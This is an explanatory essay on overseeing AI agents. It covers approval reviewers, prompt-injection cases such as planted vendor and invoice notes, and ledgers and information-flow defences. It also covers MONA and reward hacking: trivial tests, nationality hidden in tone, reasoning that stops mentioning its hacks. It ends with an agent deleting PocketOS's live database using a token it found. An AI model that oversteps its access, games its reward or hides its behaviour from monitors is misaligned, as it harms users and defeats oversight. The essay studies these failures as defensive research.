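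Most of these errors had more to do with missing information than with poor judgement. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files. The key allowed it to remove only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, the miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to stronger models had not reliably helped.

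Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common review procedure, with and without tool results. Showing reviewers the tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the added sentence was included, but did not reduce misses overall without it. The difference was greatest for jobs that the agent cancelled by number, where the reviewers missed 60% of improper cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. A reviewer that knows the user may cancel only their own jobs still has to find out whose job it is. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does to protect against planted instructions, therefore makes reviewers miss more improper actions in cases like this, although the study did not test whether attackers could exploit the extra information.

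Even a clear rule did not always decide the outcome. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects small or reversible. But a user who says "only my files" presumably wants that limit to hold even when someone else's files are easy to restore.

When the three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an improper action in 384 runs. Stating the limits beforehand worked better than any of the reviewers. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the original miss rates don't apply to everyday coding. The added sentences were also complete because they came from the answer key, whereas real users will forget some of their own rules. Still, an employer could write down who owns what once and give it to every agent, which would be a form of environment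 oversight that takes fairly little effort.

### Dangerous actions that never reach the edge

A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox can only judge actions that cross that edge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent attempts 15 dangerous actions over several months. Ten cross the edge, such as sending a customer list to an outside address. The reviewer can't judge the other five because they stay inside the project folder, where a live price list is stored alongside the code. Three overwrite prices, and two delete work that nobody has saved elsewhere.

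Suppose a coding agent attempts 15 harmful actions, of which ten cross the sandbox boundary and five stay inside it. A reviewer that catches 90% of the crossings stops nine actions. The other six go ahead, because the reviewer misses one crossing and doesn't check the five actions inside the sandbox.

| Change to the arrangement (invented counts) | Harmful crossings | Harmful actions inside | Total |
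|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The same reviewer, with the price list moved out of the agent's reach | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this case, moving one file prevents three times as much harm as perfecting the reviewer. Hourly backups would not prevent the last two deletions, but they would make most of the lost work recoverable. The comparison would change if nearly all the danger came from actions that cross the sandbox's edge, so whoever sets up a sandbox has to know what is in it.

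Something similar happened in an independent test of auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 maintenance tasks in April and examined 253 actions that changed something. The agent often could not find the command to delete stored objects or cancel jobs, so it edited the project file that listed them. Ninety-three of the 253 actions were project edits like this, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those were unsafe.

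Of the 142 unsafe actions, 91 went to the reviewer, which blocked 27. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17% miss rate. But even a perfect reviewer would not have stopped the other 51 actions, which were edits it was never shown. Anthropic leaves project edits unreviewed because people can reverse them, which is sound for source code. However, if a running system reads its instructions from a file in the same folder, an edit to that file may do damage before anyone looks at its history.

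Omissions, such as failing to make a backup, don't trigger a review at the sandbox's edge either. The reviewer may notice a missing backup when the agent asks to change the original, but only if it can tell that no backup exists.

### Auto mode and manual approval in real sessions

The reviewer also has to compare well with the people it replaces. It blocked far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, but those testers weren't working on their own projects. The closest evidence from ordinary work is the comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious unrequested harm.

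Anthropic took the sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each one from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and there is reason to expect the manual group to look worse because some users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to work on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious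 harm, and the rate could be higher there even if people and the reviewer were equally good at catching mistakes.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the proportion with serious harm would fall even if the number of serious cases stayed the same. The experiment with planted commands also favored auto mode, so auto mode is probably safer than leaving approval to the average user. But showing whether the difference is anywhere near as large as 6.3 to 2.4 would require a trial that randomly assigned similar work to each mode.

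### Willison's objection

When auto mode first appeared in March, the programmer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that a check based on a model is inherently unpredictable. Willison wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. One of the reviewing model's default exceptions allowed an agent to install the packages a project lists, so the review would not stop the agent from installing one that someone had tampered with.

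After Anthropic published its August results, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the reviewer still let through 11% of the planted commands, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The remaining risk was a reason to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

If a company's agents attempt 20 dangerous actions in a year and the reviewer misses each with a probability of 11%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. The company can tolerate that if the worst such action would waste an afternoon's work, but not if it could destroy the company's customer records.

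Anthropic writes that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can do. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through an attacker, a careless user or the model. OpenAI tells customers whose reviewer handles too many routine requests to redraw the sandbox's boundary before loosening the reviewer's policy. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. They don't expect such systems ever to offer guarantees, and they caution that a model hiding its intentions might pass the review.

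Fixed limits have weaknesses that Willison, who prefers them, somewhat understates. A sandbox applies its rules consistently, but a person has to choose them. When Anthropic let an agent contact one approved internet address, it found that it had also allowed anything that could be done through that address, including moving files to someone else's account. After someone outside the company reported the problem, Anthropic closed the gap by letting through only requests that carry the agent's own session credentials. Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a sealed virtual machine, and customers' security teams complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

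Some companies combine the two. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode for work that runs overnight but block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. Gusto limits its agents' permissions before the reviewer considers any action. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he doesn't like Claude dealing with them on his behalf.

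## An invoice task in which permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

An approver can read a request carefully, find nothing wrong with it and still approve a breach. Hossain and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. An agent has to check a company's supplier invoices, and the user says that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection, which leads it to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

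The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is the raw rows that the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Refusing that step would not have been a good solution either, because an agent may well need the rows in a working file to add them up.

Sending report.csv is therefore a cumulative violation, whereas sending the invoices to a competitor would be a local one. Rest might help an approver with approval fatigue, but it would not help here because the request to send report.csv doesn't contain the evidence of the violation.

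This can also happen without an attacker. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the user had authorised. In the paper's example, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email also searches a manager's mailbox for material. The models best at completing the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data early on. The researchers built the tasks to be tempting, so these rates don't measure ordinary use. But the tasks could usually be completed within bounds, as at least one run did on 86% of those analysed.

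### Tracing a file back to its sources

Hossain and colleagues propose a system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs each operation, its exact details, the files involved and the effects. The recorder doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. From this log, a program builds a graph of which file came from which, who received copies and who gained access.

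The graph follows one main rule. If the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) stands for the ancestry of a file z, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the ancestry of every input, even if nothing from that input ended up in it. Because report.csv comes from the raw invoices, the invoices stay in its ancestry and in that of any copy the agent makes under another name.

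Before a consequential action, the program works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. The verdict is "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect breaks the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. In this table, totals.csv and notes.csv are invented examples that illustrate the other two verdicts.

| File to be sent to the auditor | What the record contains | Verdict |
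|---|---|---|
| report.csv | The agent copied rows from the raw invoices | Violation |
| totals.csv | The agent added up the raw invoices by supplier | Allowed |
| notes.csv | A tool created the file, but its inputs are missing from the log | Unknown |

The program can't tell the first two files apart by ancestry alone, because genuine totals also come from the raw rows. It has to check how the agent derived each file against the words "summary totals only", which may be less clear than they look. If a supplier sent only one invoice, for example, that supplier's total is the raw figure. Hossain and colleagues accept that their definitions guarantee nothing when a policy is ambiguous or a tool has unrecorded effects.

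### Showing the approver the combined consequence

One way to use the ledger is to show its findings to a person. The approval screen quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact file and recipient, and displays above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It also shows that approval would send the file to the auditor. The approver decides whether that would violate the restriction.

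Hossain and colleagues tested this on 80 volunteers, with 20 using each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them violations, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | What the approver saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
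| Log | The details, the user's restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell by about six points as the screens grew more detailed, much less than the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals.

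The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where it should have helped most. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these violations with the ledger and the same number with the log. The groups are small, but one sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others. Hossain and colleagues suggest laying out the chain step by step.

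People approved about a quarter of the violations even when they were shown the consequence, and they had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests were improper. They would probably do worse in an office where violations are rare. The statements they read were also correct, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a mistake in the ledger.

Reading the evidence took about twice as long as answering an ordinary prompt. Reviewing the 720 requests that left the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex would take more than six and a half hours at 33 seconds each, so this remedy is practical only if something else has already cut the number of requests.

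### Letting a program block the action

The second remedy uses the same record but lets a program block the action. Hossain and colleagues tested it on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 24 attack scenarios held out from development. The block reduced the number of malicious runs in which the Llama agent caused a forbidden effect from 52 of 120 (43.3%) to 6 (5.0%). For the Qwen agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the block, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

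In a separate test, the researchers gave the program 120 points at which the next action would break the policy. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones.

The full program caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, mostly because it tracked earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files and only 16 without any accumulated state. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent that handled a user's calendar under a limit on total disclosure. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A check on whether each action fitted the task left 20 breaches, while a check that kept a running total left none and blocked no harmless runs.

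For the invoice task, blocking looks more reliable than asking a person, although the two studies used different measures and can't be compared directly. The main weakness of blocking is that it needs a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the log, the program caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Because it also blocked every unknown case, the agent completed just 76.7% of its harmless runs. Such gaps could easily occur in practice, because many companies use services that don't report every change to a common log. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That seems a better use of an approver's 33 seconds than reviewing files whose history is already clear.

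### Keeping the raw rows away from the email tool

Under the third remedy, the agent never has both the raw rows and a way to send them out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to check an agent's access for dangerous combinations. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
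- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, either by a person or by some other reliable check.

The invoice agent has all three, because it reads vendors' notes, holds raw invoices and can send files to an outsider. It would be hard to keep vendors' text out of a job that involves their invoices. If the agent couldn't send files, a person would have to send the file and notice the raw rows in it. It is better to remove the agent's access to the raw data. An ordinary program can add up the invoices and pass only the totals to the agent that writes to the auditor.

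The Rule of Two permits this choice, but it also permits an agent that holds the raw rows and an email tool, provided the agent reads nothing untrustworthy. That restriction would stop the vendor's planted note, but the agent could still send the rows by mistake, as the overreaching models in the study by Cao and colleagues suggest. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

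Dividing a job among several agents can also appear to satisfy the Rule of Two when it doesn't. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent read email, and others checked invoices, approved payments, made payments and coordinated the work. Each agent kept to the rule. But they passed text to one another, so a supplier's words could reach agents that saw private records and could act on them.

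Alhindi tested this with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed the account. No payment went to the new account during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old one, but the next payment would have. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

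This result comes from one team, one malicious email and one fairly weak model, GPT-4o mini. The repair also works only because the job needs a few fixed facts. A program like this couldn't help an agent summarise a customer's complaint, because the agent would need to read the customer's own words.

Limiting tools without limiting data is less effective. In a separate test, Alhindi gave each agent only the functions its task needed, which cut successful prompt injections from 48% to 7%. In about half the remaining attacks, the agent paid the attacker using a function it needed to pay a legitimate bill. Permission to use a function, such as emailing the auditor, doesn't limit what the agent does with it.

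In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the software company Redpanda restricted the data instead, by putting a filter between agents and simulated business systems. The filter removed forbidden records and fields before the agent saw them and blocked forbidden changes. The share of trials with an exposure or a forbidden change fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share in which the agent fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The second drop overstates the loss because some of the unfiltered agents' successes involved data they should not have had. When the researchers counted only work that was both useful and safe, the filter raised completion by about 22 percentage points. In four answers, the agent still gave an exact protected value, which it had never received but had reconstructed from other information.

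### Attaching the restriction to the data

Information-flow control is a more flexible way to keep the rows from the auditor. It gives each piece of data a label that stays with it as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels record who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Anything that draws on an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

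A program checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced it. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it. If only the finance department may read the raw invoices, report.csv carries the same restriction, and the program blocks the agent from sending it to the auditor, whatever the file is called. But the genuine totals are restricted too, so someone has to decide in advance that a particular calculation produces figures the auditor may read.

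FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model. It stores the vendor's note under a placeholder, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading the note. If the agent needs information from the note, a second model with no tools reads it and answers. The system can limit that answer to yes or no so that it can't contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With no defences, 152 prompt injections succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, but none succeeded with FIDES and its policies. In tests without an attack, though, completion fell from 75% to 59% on office tasks and from 99% to 53% on banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*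 (2025) accepts the same trade-off on principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, so the agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair to information-flow control. An ordinary agent completes more tasks, but in practice it has to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that agents completed without asking anyone. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. A new version, which tells the agent about the policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%.

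The new version also lets the user vouch for a source instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but the single decision matters more, because if the user overlooks a planted instruction in an email, approving the email makes that instruction trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop any attack they were asked about, but that is hard to accept given the results from the four interfaces.

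### A leak that no single run reveals

Labels and ledgers both track data as it moves, but an agent can also reveal information through its choices. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. With the same slots free, the assistant offers one slot when the user has an ordinary meeting and a different one when the meeting is a confidential interview. Each message is harmless, but someone who learns the pattern can work out when the user has an interview.

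Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time can't catch this without false alarms. Each run obeys the rule by itself, so a monitor that never flags an innocent run has to let them all through. Nine language models almost never objected when they judged the agent's actions one by one, but eight of them flagged the leak every time when they saw both runs together. The danger may be small for now, since the researchers found no such leak in 80 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

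The theorem applies to monitoring, so an employer can avoid the problem by controlling what the agent sees. In the invoice task, an agent with the raw rows might list suppliers in an order that reflects which invoices are in dispute. If the agent that writes to the auditor has received only the totals, nothing in its email can depend on the individual rows. But that agent also can't explain an unusual total, so someone in the finance department has to answer when the auditor asks about one.

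## Training a model with approval of each step

In the cases so far, approval determines whether a trained agent's proposed action goes ahead. Developers can also use approval during training, as a score for each step the model takes. The score doesn't block the step, but it changes which steps the model is likely to take in future.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed something close to this in 2014, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating, whereas a goal-directed agent picks whatever action it expects to achieve its goal. Christiano later restated the idea in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where the agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), how good the overseer would think *a* is on reflection.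 The agent predicts these ratings, so it doesn't have to ask the overseer each time.

Christiano's main reason was that design mistakes would do less damage. If designers give a capable agent the wrong goal, it has a motive to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. An approval-directed agent with an apathetic overseer does lacklustre work, and it accepts correction as long as the overseer approves of being able to correct it. Judging actions is also easier for the overseer than judging outcomes, which for a powerful agent could mean evaluating the whole future. Designers could start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

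The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to both itself and the overseer. In chess, it plays the move the overseer thinks best, even if it can see a better one.

Ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer would instead rate a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, the agent takes the detour.

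### Which step gets the credit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them enough alone. Multi-step hacks are the training counterpart of the invoice agent's cumulative violation.

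Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes which rewards count towards a step. Let r(i) be the reward at step i, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + … up to the last step

MONA trains it to maximise only

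I(i) + A(i)

where I(i) is the immediate reward and A(i) is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can write varied tests or very easy ones. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct, so both sets score 0.9. The finished program passes 60% of the varied tests and all the easy ones. With these invented numbers and γ = 1, the first step earns the following credit:

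| Tests the model writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests because they earn 0.4 more than varied ones. Under MONA, both earn the same. If the overseer slightly prefers varied tests and gives the easy ones 0.8, MONA pushes the model towards varied tests, but under ordinary training the easy ones still earn more, 1.8 compared with 1.5.

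The overseer in the table never noticed that the easy tests were a trick. The model gains from writing them only through the score they make possible later, and MONA doesn't count that score when rewarding the step that wrote the tests. An overseer who sees nothing wrong gives both sets of tests the same mark, which is enough to remove the incentive to write the easy ones. MONA would encourage easy tests only if the overseer preferred them. However, equal marks don't correct a model that already tended to write easy tests before training.

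Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general version of this. Under MONA, a model choosing an action has an incentive to influence its current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. The model can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained models with both methods in three settings. In the two settings with language models, the methods used the same step-by-step rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

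The experiment on tests resembles the example above. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, and a second copy scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The model then wrote a program and earned credit for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

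After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorts. This model earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had withheld.

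In the loan experiment, the model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers designed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched their finances only 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

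With ordinary training, the model scored above that limit, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, for instance by dwelling on information missing from the form. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's decisions got much worse by the rigged standard. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the change did not affect it.

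The last setting is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The model should push one box into the hole, and the camera then detects it and ends the game. But each box earns a point, so the model can score higher by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data that the DeepMind team had released for a small neural network trained on this game. After ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%.

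The test-writing experiment is better evidence than the grid result that MONA works even when the overseer misses the trick, although the grid result looks the most impressive. In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated the approval scores from a player that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer. In the test-writing experiment, the overseer deliberately ignored the flaw that the model went on to exploit. But that experiment had only two steps, and the researchers designed it so that the trick would earn more reward. They also tried a setting in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, but with ordinary training the agents never settled on collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

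### What MONA gives up

A model trained this way does not learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. MONA can still produce a model that is better than its overseer, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, an ideally trained model does at least as well as the expert.

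In the grid world, random errors were added to the overseer's scores. The less accurate the scores were, the more future steps the model had to consider to finish the task. Considering more steps also made it more likely to discover the trick with the camera. Developers can compromise by counting the rewards of only the next few steps, but they won't know in advance how many steps an unknown trick needs.

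Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a program trained on examples of the game. In the best run, the player never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, which is plausible because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating also means little, because a player that can hardly push one box into the hole has little chance to cheat by pushing in two. Heath's overseer had also learned to recognise cheating, so the study doesn't test whether MONA works with an overseer that can't.

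Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's foresight in the loan experiment by showing it how things turned out. They passed each summary to a separate, unchanging model and scored the summary by the decision that model made. The trained model learned to sway those decisions through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again determined who got a loan. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible, not on what it leads to. Bainbridge gave the opposite advice, to check effects rather than sequences, but that advice was meant for catching an operator's mistakes. An operator isn't retrained thousands of times to get past the check, as a model is when the check is also its reward.

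MONA does not protect against hacking that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is another example. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as models become able to do more damage in one step.

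Someone overseeing training has more time than a developer facing a permission prompt. Nobody is waiting for the action to run, so a team could spend days on a difficult judgement. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the loss in performance outweighs the risks those systems pose. They advise developers to look harder for reward hacking first.

### Removing the shortcut

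Developers who find a hack can leave the training method alone and change the task so that the hack no longer works. This applies environment oversight to training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a clear case. Its developers were training models to repair and write software, and noticed that some were looking up the answers instead of working them out. On a task from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, the model searched the project's saved history, found the real developers' repair, and changed the code to match. In another task, it copied a finished version of the missing code from a neighbouring folder.

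The developers removed the spare copies of the code and the history that revealed the repairs. They also isolated and restored the files that test the model's work, so a model couldn't raise its score by changing the tests.

Repairs like these can work better than punishing the model. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) tests a procedure that detects suspicious attempts during training and closes any loopholes they reveal, without penalising the attempts. During training, 0.06% of attempts used a hack, compared with 36.9% without the procedure. On unrepaired tasks the models had not seen in training, the share solved in at least one of eight tries rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The procedure also did better than reward penalties that used the same detector.

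A model tends to learn shortcuts first on the hardest tasks, where genuine solutions are rare. If developers drop those tasks, the model loses its most useful practice. If they keep the tasks but ignore the dishonest attempts, the remaining attempts may all fail and score zero, so the model can't learn which was better. If they close the loophole instead, the model can score only with an honest solution.

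But someone has to find the loophole, which MONA does not require. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a separate "hack agent" to attack the training tasks. The agent found many routes that the developers had not seen during training, and they repeated the process until it found no more. This is a sensible way to search, but there may still be loopholes that this agent could not find.

Removing leaked answers also doesn't help when the tests are too weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from one model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the model's change passed the tests but behaved differently from the real repair in a case the problem description covered. A model trained on these attempts would learn from wrong answers marked as right, even if it never looked for a shortcut.

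### A penalty on the wrong thing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

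Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, explains that the 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, every 100 at the start of training had become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning had risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the measures are indirect, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

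The penalty applied to what the model wrote about a shortcut, while the shortcut itself still earned a reward. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it can also stop mentioning the shortcut and keep the reward. Fixing the task would have removed the reward for the shortcut, and so would MONA if the shortcut took several steps.

But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee candid reasoning. In one of the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

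Developers have a practical reason to preserve whatever candour a model's reasoning has. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI, found that a model could catch reward hacking by another model far better if it had access to that model's reasoning, not only its actions and answers. The monitoring model could be the weaker of the two. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why.

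## A deleted database and a test left open to the internet

Experiments with planted commands measure how often an approver or a reviewer model misses a dangerous action, but not how much damage follows, which depends on what the action can reach. In 2026, agents took harmful actions against a real business and real software developers, and the organisations involved published enough detail to work out what would have stopped the agents.

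### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. It kept its data with Railway, a company that runs other companies' programs and databases. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes away from customers.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume. The volume held PocketOS's live data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

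The token allowed this because it gave access to everything in the account. Railway also issues tokens limited to one team's workspace or to one project, and a project token can be narrowed further to a single environment such as staging. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab admits in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had not made the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it broader powers than the job required. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused to delete the live volume.

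The deletion also took effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their systems, had 48 hours to undo it, but they had no way to undo a deletion if a program sent the instruction directly to Railway. The delay therefore didn't protect customers whose agents deleted a volume this way by mistake.

Crane believed that the same call had also wiped every recent backup, and this belief shaped the next few days.

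### The founder's account and the host's

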